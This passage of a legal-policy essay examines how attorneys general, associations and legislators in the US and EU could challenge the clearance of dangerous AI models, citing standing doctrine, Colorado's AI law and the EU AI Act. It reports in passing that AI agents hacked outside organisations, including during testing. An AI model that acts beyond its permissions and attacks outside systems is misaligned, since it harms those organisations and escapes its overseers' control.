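Attorneys general resemble Brazil's public prosecutors because they have salaried lawyers and can demand documents before they sue. Their power to demand documents has limits. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Most are also elected politicians, who may prefer a famous defendant. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was being singled out over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is a fair objection to an order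 that would restrain only one company, but it is not a defence to a proven break-in.

Other claimants want the opposite. In October the leaders of several AI companies supported an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit accusing four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down. A court order would give the companies some protection from such claims, because obeying a judge is not making an agreement with competitors.

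### What legislatures could change

Congress could let people sue over the clearance of a model, but after *Lujan* it would have to choose claimants with an injury of their own. It could, for example, let hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure sue when an agency cleared a model without testing its ability to attack their systems. They would still have to show a real risk to themselves, though it would help if the law specified the danger. To limit the number of cases, Congress could require 60 days' notice before a suit, as some environmental laws do, so that officials have time to correct a mistake.

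Some American legislators have chosen the opposite course. Colorado's AI law gave the attorney general exclusive power to enforce it, with penalties of $20,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). This protects companies from private lawsuits under the law, but nobody else can enforce it if the attorney general does nothing.

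A duty to publish test results would probably help associations more than a new right to sue. If an agency withheld the results, an association could probably establish standing under *Akins*. If the agency published them, the association would have the evidence it needs. Developers would object that the results reveal trade secrets. xAI has made that argument against a California law requiring companies to publish a summary of their training data, as LawAI explains. The argument is weaker for test results, which describe what a model can do and need not reveal how the developer built it. A stronger objection is that detailed results could help attackers. An agency could publish the scores and its conclusions, and let a judge read the rest in private.

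The EU has gone further in one respect, because Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority without showing injury. But the Commission, not the national authorities, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and the Act gives only companies that build products on those models a specific right to complain to it. Article 85 also doesn't guarantee complainants a decision. Under the EU's data protection law, a person can go to court if the authority fails to report on their complaint within three months. Legislators could copy that rule into the AI Act.

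Article 110 connects the AI Act to the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved consumer organisations sue companies in national courts. An organisation that wants an injunction doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was negligent. This route would be useful for people misled by a chatbot, but it fits the hospital case badly, because the patients would be victims of a criminal who used the model, and the developer would say they were not its consumers. The developer could also argue that only the Commission may enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

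Neither article would help if the AI Act didn't cover the conduct. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, but legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and several of the known incidents happened during testing.

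In the invented case, the most useful EU reform would be extending internal review from environmental law to the AI Act. The association could then ask the Commission to reconsider its decision to accept the developer's commitments, and could challenge a refusal in the General Court. It would still have to show that the Commission had broken the AI Act, so legislators would need to state clearly which risks the Commission must examine before it closes a case.
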